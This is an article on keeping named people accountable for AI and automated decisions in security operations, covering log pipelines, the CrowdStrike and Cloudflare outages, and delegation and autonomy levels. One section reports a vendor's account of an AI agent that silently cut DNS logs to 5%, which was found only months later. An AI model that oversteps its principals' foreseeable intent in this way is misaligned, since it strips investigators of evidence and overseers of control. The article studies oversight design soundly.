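# Human oversight of AI in security operations: keeping a named person behind each decision about data

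## What security operations involve, and what it means for nobody to decide

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. Hubbard writes in *The Augmented Analyst*, an article for the training company SANS Institute, that every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the resulting alerts, investigates those that matter and responds to the real ones. The data, which practitioners call telemetry, consists of the logs and event records that computers, networks and applications send to the security team.

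No team can read all of its telemetry, or even all of the alerts that software extracts from it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. So software does most of the handling, and AI now does part of that work. Each step involves a choice about what to keep, what to treat as suspicious or what to shut down. Human oversight in this field means keeping an identifiable person behind those choices, though many of them do not look like choices when they take effect.

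### One login, from laptop to containment

Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in to her work laptop at 2:14 a.m. after eleven wrong passwords. She may have forgotten the password, or someone else may have guessed it.

If its audit settings are configured to log logins, the laptop records the time, the account, the address the attempt came from and the result. Those settings are the earliest choice on the path. An administrator may have set them, or the laptop may still run on defaults. A small program called a forwarder then sends the record onward, if someone has installed one. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners abroad, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that check passwords for a whole company. Events on the other two never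 reach the security team.

Next the record enters the telemetry pipeline, the software that filters, translates, masks and routes telemetry before the team stores or searches it. The pipeline translates records because products use different field names (one writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress") and different time zones. It filters them because most vendors of the central system charge by the quantity of logs it takes in, and because too many logs cause false alarms and slow the system down. The Australian Signals Directorate describes filtering at the source machine, at the forwarder and at the entrance to the central system, so several groups of engineers may each be discarding data. Their choices determine whether the clerk's login is kept, under which field names, and where it goes.

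If a record survives filtering, it reaches the SIEM (security information and event management), the central system that stores telemetry and runs detection rules on it. Each rule describes a pattern and raises an alert when that pattern appears. For example, a rule might look for ten failed logins followed by a successful one on the same account within five minutes. Someone chose those numbers, or a vendor set them and the customer left them unchanged. The rule also depends on which events reach the SIEM. If a pipeline filter discards failed logins as noise, the SIEM receives only the successful login and raises no alert.

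An alert that fires joins a queue with alerts from other tools. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 86% of respondents act on alerts from endpoint security software, which runs on laptops and servers, while 78% act on SIEM alerts and 77% on reports from users. More software then sorts the queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research on this step, describes it as filtering, prioritising, correlating and adding context to existing alerts to determine which warrant an analyst's attention. On a busy night nobody reaches the low-ranked alerts, so ranking an alert low has much the same effect as dismissing it.

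An analyst opens the alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on about fourteen months of research inside the SOC of a large university, where 10 to 20 student analysts, each working 10 to 20 hours a week, handled alerts alongside two full-time analysts. An analyst there gathers evidence from tools and logs, judges whether the activity is harmless or needs escalation, and writes the result into a ticket. The analysts needed local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts as well as formal procedures. In the clerk's case, that might mean knowing that payroll staff work late at the end of the month.

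The last step is containment, which stops an attack from spreading. Here it would mean cutting the laptop off from the network or suspending the account. The analyst may do this, ask a senior colleague, or find that software has already done it. If the clerk was only forgetful, containment may delay the salaries.

The analyst is probably the first person to look at this login. By then, settings have already determined that the laptop recorded it, that the pipeline kept it, that it matched a rule, and that it ranked high enough for the analyst to open. Someone chose some of those settings with the consequences in mind, while others simply came with the product.

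### Scripts and AI agents

Much of this automation is older than today's AI. SOAR platforms (security orchestration, automation and response) run playbooks, which are predefined sets of actions for specific events. A playbook for the clerk's login might isolate the laptop and open a ticket whenever the rule fires on an account with access to salary data. Anyone can read the playbook beforehand, and the same inputs lead to the same action. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may treat regular behaviour as an incident and disrupt services. It suggests that choosing what to automate may require legal or compliance experts as well as engineers.

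An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and chooses its own steps toward a goal. Its operator sets the goal and gives it tools to act with, such as tools for querying logs or disabling an account. Given the same login, an agent might look up the address, read the clerk's earlier logins and then suspend her account. With slightly different evidence, it might close the alert instead.

Oversight depends on where the human choice stops. The person who writes a playbook chooses the action for a whole class of events, whereas the person who deploys an agent chooses its goal and what it may touch but leaves the action open. Oversight of playbooks can also weaken, since their authors change jobs and nobody rereads the file, but anyone who opens the file can find the choice in it. With an agent, there may be no line that records a person's choice of action. When CISA (2026), the US cyber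 security agency, announced joint guidance with agencies from four other countries in May, it listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents.

Vendors describe a gradual handover of decisions to AI. According to Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article that promotes the vendor Exaforce, most teams start with an AI that investigates alerts and recommends actions for an analyst to approve, then let it act alone on the types of alert where its record is good. This is a vendor's account of its own customers, but the sequence is plausible.

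### How much SOC work AI now does

The 2026 surveys mostly count people who use AI. None of the figures below measures the share of alerts or working hours that AI handles.

The most useful survey is Crowley's, with 444 respondents who work in monitoring or security operations. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools: 36% said that AI was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and 43% said that they used it outside the defined workflow. The rest either worked where the tools are prohibited or did not know. The survey's web page, SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), gives the figure as 79% "of SOCs", although the survey counted individuals. The survey is also not fully independent, because the security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored it and SANS sells training of the sort that the report recommends. Still, the 43% is striking for the question of who decides,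 because those analysts consult AI individually, often with no agreed way to check its output and nobody responsible for how they use it.

A separate SANS survey of 536 security and IT practitioners had similar results. *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that only 27% call their deployment mature production and that 63% report significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. Many vendors sponsored this survey too. Matt Bromiley, who wrote it, said in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Two-thirds of them had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year.

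In the SOC-CMM maturity report's benchmark of roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% reported excellent value from AI, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) tagged to the vendor Conifers.

Estimates of AI agent use vary widely. Dropzone AI, which sells agents for SOCs, cites Gartner's figures in *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. In June 2026, the research firm put stand-alone AI agents for SOCs at 1% to 5% market penetration, against 20% to 50% for the AI assistants inside existing products. In Dropzone AI's own survey, which Kelly (2026) reported in November in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, which Kohgadai (2026) wrote for the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 40% of 250 respondents used AI of some sort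 in their SOC.

The 1% to 5% and the 39% are unlikely to describe the same thing. Different samples probably explain part of the gap, and loose definitions another part, since Gartner also warns of "agent washing", or calling any AI feature an agent. The low figure looks more believable for stand-alone agents, because a company that sells them has little to gain from understating their spread, but this is a guess. The SANS figures give firmer evidence that about four in five SOC practitioners use AI somewhere, and that fewer than half of those users do so inside a defined workflow.

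### The DNS logs that an agent thinned out

*5 security data decisions AI should assist, not own*, a June 2026 post on Cribl's company blog, describes a case in which "nobody made the decision at all." In 2025 a security team handed its log filtering to an AI agent. Log volume fell by 40%, costs came down and nobody complained. Six months later, during an incident investigation, the team discovered that the agent had been cutting back DNS logs from some endpoints. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, so its logs show which sites a computer tried to reach, and these may include a server that an intruder controls. The agent had kept only 5% of the records, and the investigators could not fill the gaps.

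This story is weak evidence. The team is anonymous, so no outsider can check it, and Cribl sells pipeline software and gains when readers worry about their pipelines. The post also doesn't say what instructions the agent had, whether it kept a record of its changes, or whether the missing logs would have altered the outcome. The story works better as an illustration, because the mechanism is plausible. Any manager would notice the 40% saving in the costs, but the 5% sample became apparent only when someone searched for particular lookups from a particular machine.

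### When has a person decided?

"Nobody decided" is an easy thing to say after something has gone wrong, so it needs a test. A workable one sets four conditions. A person has decided something if:

- they knew that there was a choice;
- they could see its likely consequences;
- they had the authority and the time to choose otherwise;
- the organisation has named them as the one who answers for it.

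Where a choice has real consequences and nobody meets these conditions, it is an unmade decision: it took effect although no identifiable person considered it with the authority to choose otherwise. The conditions can fail separately. A junior engineer may see exactly what a filter will do and have no power to stop it. An analyst with two hundred AI recommendations to approve in an hour knows perfectly well that each is a choice and has no time to make it. (Even with time, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias.)

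In Cribl's case, the candidates are the engineer who switched the agent on, whoever approved the project, and the manager who welcomed the savings. All of them may have known that the team was choosing to automate its filtering. But by Cribl's account, none of them knew that DNS logs from certain machines were at stake, so none meets the test's first condition, and meeting the others would not be enough. Somebody presumably had the authority to say no, but could not use it without knowing there was something to refuse.

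Managers delegate all the time, and no one wants a human signature on every discarded log line. But a delegation reasonably covers only what the person who gave it could foresee, so switching the agent on was not necessarily a decision about everything it did afterwards. If the manager had written that the agent could sample any source that no detection rule uses, down to 5%, then thinning the DNS logs would have been the manager's decision, and possibly a poor one. An instruction to bring the volume down covers the thinning much less convincingly. Cribl's post doesn't specify which instruction the agent had, so we have only Cribl's word that the decision was "unmade".

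A bad decision differs from one that nobody made. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that accepts, through a risk assessment, that its SIEM will collect logs from only a certain percentage of desktop computers. If an intruder breaks into a desktop outside that percentage, the choice may look foolish, but someone made it, for reasons that others can examine and correct.

In a technical fault, a system does not do what its owners set it to do. For example, machines stop producing logs, or a query fails and returns no report, and the staff assume there is nothing to report. Nobody chose that outcome. In Cribl's case, the team wanted fewer logs and got them, so the agent did not malfunction in this way, as far as the post shows.

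A decision, a fault and an unmade decision can look identical from the outside. In the organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 password servers, a manager may have left two out because the old machines could not handle the extra load. That was a decision, and colleagues can argue with it. Or the forwarder may have crashed on those two, which is a fault, and an engineer can restart it. Or the installation may have followed a list made before the two newest servers were added, and nobody checked it against the network. In that case the decision is unmade, and restarting the forwarder will not help, because the next new server will also be missing from the list until somebody has the job of keeping it up to date.

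## Finding the choices that systems make without a person

Choices that systems make without a person are hard to find because nobody remembers making them. But they tend to arise in a few ways, and a team that knows those ways can search for them.

### How a choice passes into a system

Often a manager sets a target and software works out how to meet it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank whose managers want profitable loans. A machine-learning system predicts from past repayments who is likely to repay, so no manager wrote the rule that turns down a particular applicant. The paper warns that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as such systems need, and that the systems will not fill the gaps with common sense. "Cut log volume by 30%" is such an objective. The easiest way to meet it is to discard the most numerous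 records, which mostly show ordinary activity such as successful logins. But an intruder with a stolen password also produces successful logins, and investigators need those records to trace the intruder. Cribl's story of the thinned DNS logs fits this pattern if the agent was told only to reduce volume.

A default setting can take effect with even less thought. Suppose the forwarder on each machine discards new records by default when its buffer is full. The buffer never fills on most days, but an attack that produces thousands of events a minute fills it, and the machine under attack starts losing records. The vendor's engineers may have chosen the default for a sensible reason, to protect the machine's memory, but they knew nothing about this customer. The customer's administrators may never have seen the setting.

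When someone approves a class of changes, it can look as if they approved each one. A SOC manager might read twenty updates to a vendor's detection rules, find nothing wrong, and let later ones install automatically. This is reasonable, since nobody has time to read them all. But the next update might add an exception for a remote-access tool that the company's staff never use, and an intruder could then use that tool without triggering an alert. Nobody in the company would have considered that exception, even though the manager had approved the vendor's updates in general.

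A system's behaviour can also change after somebody has approved it. Suppose a team tests an AI triage tool for a month and then lets it close the alerts that it rates as harmless. The vendor later replaces the model inside. The settings page looks the same, but the tool now closes a third more alerts, including some that the old model would have passed to analysts. Goldhammer (2026), in *Who decides when we don't?*, a blog post for the consultancy PwC, claims that one change in data or model tuning can spread through hundreds of dependent systems before anyone notices, but he gives no data for this. People's behaviour can change as well. Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, an opinion piece, warn that tools meant to support security analysts can quietly replace them. The approval would then remain in place without the analysts' judgment that it relied on.

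Splitting a task among teams or agents can produce a result that none of them intended. Suppose one team masks login records by replacing every user name with "USER". Another saves space by deleting duplicate records from the same minute. A third writes a rule that counts failed logins from each address to detect password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts. If an attacker tries 200 accounts from one address in the same minute, the masked records look alike, the pipeline keeps only one, and the rule counts a single failed login. Each team did its job properly, but nobody was responsible for checking the combined effect of the steps.

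Silence counts as consent when a system acts unless somebody objects. A tool might propose to switch off detection rules that have not fired for a year, email the list to an engineer, and go ahead after seven days without a reply. If the engineer is on holiday, it will look from the record as if she had a chance to refuse, although she never saw the list. Shorter windows are worse. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes operators of Patriot missile systems who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked training in a complex system. Timeouts before containment raise the same problem in a SOC.

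### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Two well-documented failures show what can happen when a company approves a class of changes. CrowdStrike sells security software whose sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike tests each new version of the sensor automatically and manually, then releases it to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of matching patterns so that the sensor can recognise new attack techniques. In July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had no comparable way to hold them back.

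According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), on 5 March the company stress-tested a new type of pattern and released the first pattern of that type. Three more followed in April without trouble. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it released another two, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. CrowdStrike says that for the July release it relied on the March test, the success of the earlier patterns, and its automated validator, but only the validator had examined the new patterns.

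The validator was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply 21 input values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this pattern type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read a value there. One of the July patterns required a specific value in that field, and the validator passed that pattern. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read past the end, and crashed Windows.

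CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

People wrote these patterns, since CrowdStrike's detection engineers develop the matching criteria. But neither of the company's reports describes anyone running the two new patterns on a test machine before release, or asking whether to send them to every customer at once. A customer who had deliberately stayed two sensor versions behind might also have wrongly believed that the delay applied to new patterns.

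### Cloudflare's bot-management file of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that a bot sent each request. The model needs a file that lists the traits, or "features", it uses. According to Cloudflare's (2025) report on the outage, a database query generated this file every five minutes, and its systems distributed the file across the whole network. That makes 288 files a day, so nobody could have inspected each one.

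At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. The query that generated a model's feature file listed a table's columns without specifying a database, because it had previously had access to only one. The change gave it access to a second database, so it returned duplicates. The model used about 60 features, and the software that handled customers' traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed.

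Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Nobody had edited the query that day. A change elsewhere altered its behaviour, and the people who approved the query in its original setting could hardly have foreseen that change.

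Customers on Cloudflare's older traffic software saw no errors, but every request received a meaningless bot score of zero. Those with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of human visitors, which they had not chosen to do. It isn't clear whether anyone at Cloudflare had considered what score a request should get when the model could not rate it.

### What the two failures do and do not show

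No AI agent caused either failure. CrowdStrike states that the patterns were separate from the AI in its product, and Cloudflare's file fed a machine-learning model but came from an ordinary query. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often agents make unwanted changes. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, although both admit embarrassing mistakes in enough technical detail for outsiders to follow the reasoning.

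The crashes were faults, since neither company wanted them. Both companies had decided that speed was generally worth the risk because attackers change their methods quickly. But nobody decided to send the particular files that caused the crashes to every machine straight away, and nobody appears to have asked whether the general reasoning held for those files.

A human signature on each file would probably not have helped much. A reviewer of CrowdStrike's pattern would have seen a normal value in the 21st field, and could have spotted the problem only by knowing that the sensor supplied just 20. Trying the file on a few machines first would have exposed the problem in both cases, and both companies have moved toward this. CrowdStrike now tests each new pattern, releases it in stages, and lets customers choose when and where to deploy it. Cloudflare's configuration changes used to reach the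 whole network within seconds, according to InfoQ (2026). By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most of them gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. It had also reviewed what its critical products should do when they cannot read a new configuration. They now use the last good one where possible. For the other cases, the company has decided individually whether to let traffic through or stop it, instead of leaving that to a default.

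Both failures were also unusually easy to notice. CrowdStrike knew within minutes or hours that something was wrong because its customers' computers stopped working, whereas the team in Cribl's story took six months to notice its missing DNS logs.

### Many hands, bugs and sinks

Philosophers and political theorists asked who answers for such outcomes long before AI agents existed. Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

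In the password-spraying example, the masking, the removal of duplicates and the counting rule each contributed to the missed attack, and each team can point to the others. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects several excuses people use in this position. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, because it would excuse each person in turn and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is not always an excuse either, since an executive who could not foresee a specific error may still be at fault if errors of that kind were probable.

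So a person can be responsible for a result she did not decide on. The manager who demanded 30% fewer logs never considered DNS records, so she did not decide to lose them, but she should have expected to lose some useful records. Anyone who says "nobody decided" to close the subject is confusing whether someone made the decision with whether someone is responsible for the result.

The idea of "many hands" describes a forgotten default poorly, because nobody in the organisation touched the setting. Thompson's later work is more helpful because he moves from blame for past outcomes to responsibility for an organisation's design. He recognises that a design results from "non-decisions" as well as decisions, often over many years, and proposes naming overseers who must watch for structural defects and correct them.

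Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and added three barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates them. The three barriers are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies own their products but deny liability for them, typically through terms of service.

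Her point about bugs is useful for reading incident reports. CrowdStrike's review correctly attributes the bad release to a bug in the validator, but the bug explains only why one check failed, not why the company released a new pattern to every customer without testing it on a running sensor. A modern example of blaming the computer is saying "the agent deleted the logs". Ownership without liability applies to defaults and vendor updates, where the vendor controls the behaviour and the customer may bear most of the loss.

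Nissenbaum's barriers fit less well where a system treats silence as consent, because the organisation does have a name on file, that of the engineer who did not object within seven days. She risks taking the blame for a choice she never had a real chance to make.

The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. A guest whose room isn't ready can complain to the clerk, but the clerk can't change the staffing, and the executive who could will never hear the complaint. For Davies, a sink works by breaking the link between the people a decision affects and the system that makes it.

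Log filtering can have the same structure. A manager sees the savings in the budget every month, but the investigator who needs the discarded logs half a year later may have no say over the filter. Davies also explains how targets shape decisions. A Working Library retells his account of Fox News's false stories about voting machines, in which nobody seems to have explicitly decided to lie. The staff understood that audience numbers came before everything else, and the later choices followed from that.

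But the idea of a sink assumes that somebody has a complaint. The investigator who will need the missing logs has nothing to complain about until she searches for them, so there is no feedback for a sink to block. The idea also does not fit CrowdStrike or Cloudflare, whose customers complained at once and whose procedures changed as a result. The more practical part of Davies's book is his "fundamental law", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. The search for unmade decisions can therefore sensibly start with everyone and everything that can change a setting.

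### A search in four steps

The team should first list every automation that has permission to change something. A list of AI projects will miss most of them, so the team should work from access rights, checking which service accounts, access keys and roles can edit the settings of forwarders, pipeline filters, detection rules, user accounts or firewalls. Two kinds of automation are easy to forget: a vendor's channel for sending out new content, as at CrowdStrike, and a scheduled query whose output another system loads, as at Cloudflare. The second is easy to miss because the query itself only reads data. For each automation, the team should record what it can change, how many machines one change reaches and how fast, who allowed it and for what purpose, and what happens if it fails or if nobody answers a request for approval. Cloudflare did part of this after its outages, when it identified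 its high-risk configuration pipelines. It also introduced a company-wide log of changes.

The team should next compare configurations and log volumes over time. For configurations, it saves a copy every day, lists the differences, and looks for a person's recorded reason behind each one. Log volumes need a separate comparison because output can change without any edit, as it did with Cloudflare's query. Growth in one source can hide a loss in another if the team only checks the total, so it should count records by source, machine and type of event, and compare each count with the same weekday a week earlier. During its recovery, CrowdStrike similarly compared the number of connected Windows sensors with the previous week's, knowing that this number normally varies by about 1%. Log counts vary more, and the team should set a separate normal range for each source.

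Weekly comparisons miss slow changes. A filter that removes another 2% of the remaining records each week doesn't stand out in any one week, but after 26 weeks it has removed about 41% of them. The team therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the average for a month that somebody has checked. Comparisons over time also can't reveal a source that has never reported, so the team has to compare the sources that do report with an independent list of the machines that should.

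The team traces each unexplained difference back to the setting that caused it. Records pass through a series of points on their way to the SIEM, and the team counts how many enter and leave each one. Records are being lost wherever fewer leave than enter. The team then looks for the rule or setting responsible and what last changed it, and keeps going until it reaches either a person's choice or a change that no one chose. "The pipeline dropped them" is not a sufficient explanation, because it doesn't show whether a person chose to drop them.

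Finally, the team applies the four-part test for a decision to everyone who might have made the choice, including the vendor's staff.

### One fall in log volume, traced

Suppose a company's SIEM normally takes in 72 million records a day. An analyst notices that the previous day's total was 64.8 million, 10% below normal. No alarm has gone off, and the company's bill will be lower.

She breaks the total down by source. Every source is close to its count from the previous Tuesday except the file servers, whose records fell from 10 million to 2.8 million. Their records of refused access and changed files look normal, but records of successful file reads fell from 8 million to 0.8 million, which accounts for the whole drop. Those records would show which documents an intruder had opened.

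The servers' own logs still hold about 8 million reads for Tuesday. The forwarders sent 8 million and the pipeline received 8 million, but it passed on only 0.8 million. These counts rule out staff opening fewer files, a retired server and a crashed forwarder as causes of the drop.

The saved copies of the pipeline's configuration show no change that week. One rule keeps only one in ten of the records labelled "low value", which matches the size of the loss. According to the ticket, the head of security engineering approved that rule in January, when the label covered only the automatic messages that servers send to confirm that they are running. A model from the pipeline's vendor assigns the labels. The inventory shows this model updates itself, and the vendor's release notes list a new version on Monday night. The new version labels successful file reads as low value.

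The head of security engineering had the authority to refuse and knew she was choosing to thin out low-value records, but in January she could not have known that file reads would become low-value in the spring. The vendor's engineers knew they were changing the labels, but they didn't know how this customer used them and had no authority over its logs. The administrator who left automatic updates on may never have thought of an update as a change to what the company keeps. None of the three passes all four parts of the test, so the decision is unmade.

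The loss of file reads would have been a decision if the head of engineering had accepted it in a ticket, and a fault if the pipeline had dropped the records because it ran out of memory.

The analyst's most urgent job is to copy the servers' own logs before new entries overwrite them, because they hold the only full record of Tuesday. The team can then restore the old version of the model and ask the head of engineering whether to keep all file reads, giving her the cost of keeping them and an example of an investigation that would need them. She may still choose to keep only one in ten. The team should also check which other filters use the vendor's label, since the same update may have changed what they discard.

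## Naming an owner and setting what may be delegated

In the file-server example, the head of security engineering learned about the missing records only after the pipeline had discarded them. She could have decided beforehand only if the company had made her responsible for those records and given her a way to learn about the vendor's new model. She would then have been the decision owner, the named person who has authority over a kind of decision and answers for its results.

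Naming an owner does little unless she also has the authority to refuse a change and the budget to cover the cost of refusing. If she can reject a filter but can't pay for the extra storage, she will probably give way when the next bill arrives. She also needs working hours for the job and information about the consequences of a change, since she can't work out from "30% fewer records" which investigations will suffer. Finally, she needs the power to stop the system herself, or through a deputy at night, without waiting for the vendor or another department.

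A company can easily mistake someone else involved in a decision for its owner. An approver accepts or rejects one proposed change, often by applying criteria that the owner wrote. The engineer who runs the tool usually knows best how it behaves, but that doesn't entitle them to decide which evidence the company can do without. The vendor picks defaults and updates for all its customers at once. An outside SOC provider, which monitors a customer's systems under contract, may have permission to isolate a payroll clerk's laptop, but if that delays salaries, the customer has to explain why.

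The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example of this division. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the tool suits its purpose and answers for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the tool and watch for model changes, and users check each draft. This is PwC's own account, and a bad draft does less harm than a lost log, but the arrangement separates the person who answers for the tool from the people who build it.

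### Five data decisions in one company

Suppose the clerk's employer is a wholesaler with 2,000 staff. It has a small security team, buys its pipeline software from a vendor, and pays an outside provider to watch alerts at night. It might divide five decisions about its data as follows.

| Decision | Decision owner | Approver of a single change | Who carries it out | Role of vendor or provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
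| Which records to discard | Head of security operations | Senior investigator | Pipeline engineer | Vendor's model suggests labels |
| How to translate records | Head of detection | Second detection engineer, after a test | Pipeline engineer | Vendor supplies translation templates |
| Where to send records | Chief information security officer | Head of security engineering | Pipeline engineer | Provider receives only the sources in its contract |
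| Which personal data to mask | Head of data governance | Data governance analyst | Pipeline engineer | Vendor's model flags likely personal data |
| When to delete stored records | General counsel | Records manager, after checking for legal holds | Storage administrator | Cloud provider deletes on instruction |

The head of security operations owns the decision to discard records because her investigators will need them. She should also hold the storage budget, so that she weighs the money saved against the records lost.

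The company's data protection officer should advise on masking rather than own it. Under Article 38(6) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the officer's other tasks must not create a conflict of interests. In the *X-FAB Dresden* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a conflict can arise when the officer determines the purposes and methods of processing personal data.

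A working version of the table would list people's names, with a deputy for each, because if a post is vacant, no one is there to refuse anything. It also needs a rule for changes that affect more than one row, like those in the password-spraying example. The wholesaler could send every proposed change to the owners of the other rows and have the chief information security officer settle disagreements.

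### Which actions a system may take alone

An owner can't approve every change, so she has to decide which ones the system may make without her. IMDA lists the reversibility and scope of an agent's actions among the factors that affect how much harm the agent can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly recommends classing actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with CISA and four other agencies.

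Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, gave IMDA an example from its own IT help desk. It graded each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk tier alone, about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer checks a selection of these in a biweekly audit. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, such as production deployments and changes to permissions.

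Dayos describes the lowest tier as fully reversible, but that seems too generous. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but whoever received it may already have copied the files. Granting an access request normally also changes somebody's permissions, so the published examples leave it unclear where the lowest tier ends and the highest begins.

When deciding what may be delegated, an organization should also consider whether an action on security data could destroy evidence. A team can undo a mistake only if someone discovers it, and deleting records may remove the only sign that the deletion was a mistake. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Filtering out records before storage has much the same effect as deleting them. Nobody can approve each discarded record,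 so an owner should approve each filter that discards them.

A reversible decision can also become irreversible. If the servers in the file-server example overwrite their own logs after three days, the team can recover every discarded record on the second day, but by the fifth it has permanently lost the records from the first two days.

Applying these criteria to four actions at the wholesaler might give these results.

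| Action | Can the team undo it? | Reach | Evidence lost | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move old firewall records to cheaper storage | Yes | One source | None | System acts; owner checks a monthly sample |
| Isolate one ordinary laptop | Yes, within minutes | One user | Little, if the laptop stays on | System acts; analyst reviews promptly |
| Translate login records differently | While the originals exist | Every rule that uses logins | None while the originals exist | System proposes; approver tests and accepts |
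| Discard successful file reads | Only until the servers overwrite their logs | Every file server | Which documents an intruder opened | Owner approves the filter |

The worst answer in a row should determine the grade. With an average, a filter would pass because it affects only one server, even if that server held the only evidence of a break-in. Reach also depends on how often the system acts, since isolating three hundred laptops in ten minutes can close an office, while isolating one is a small step.

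### Five levels of autonomy, and one simulation

Mohsin and colleagues grade the independence of the AI. They adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars and define five levels:

- At level 0, analysts read raw logs and block addresses themselves.
- At level 1, the AI scores alerts or recommends steps, and analysts decide.
- At level 2, the AI prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server, and waits for an analyst to confirm it.
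- At level 3, the AI removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates computers alone. Analysts supervise and step in when it flags something uncertain or new.
- At level 4, the AI hunts for intruders, contains ransomware, starts recovery and updates its own detection models, while people audit it periodically.

One proposed formula for choosing the level of autonomy is A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust rises with the AI's explainability and past performance, and falls with its uncertainty.

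If both weights are 0.5 and a task has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8, a trust of 0.2 gives an autonomy of 0.52, which is level 2. Raising trust to 0.5 gives 0.70, or level 3, and raising it to 0.9 gives 0.94, or level 4, although the task is just as risky. At full trust, the formula allows full autonomy for any task, regardless of its risk. A long run of correct calls on harmless alerts could therefore raise an AI to level 4 on an action that nobody can undo. An owner who uses the levels should first set a ceiling for each action, then let trust raise autonomy only up to that ceiling.

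The paper also defines human involvement as 1 − A, where A is the AI's autonomy. That may be a fair measure of the time an analyst spends on an alert, but not of the owner's responsibility. Someone still has to set the limits of a level 4 system, monitor its results and answer for them, and that job probably grows with the system's autonomy.

The case study took place in a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders, who worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. The attackers tampered with an autonomous train, a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and depth sensors in the shipping channel. CyberAlly worked mostly at levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 for low-risk tasks. The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

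These are large improvements, but the paper doesn't explain how the team measured the earlier figures. It also describes no comparison group without CyberAlly, so the defenders may have improved with practice. CyberAlly had trained on data from five of the project's exercises, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these included the exercises it reports on. It calls misclassifications "rare" without counting them, so we can't tell how often analysts accepted a wrong recommendation.

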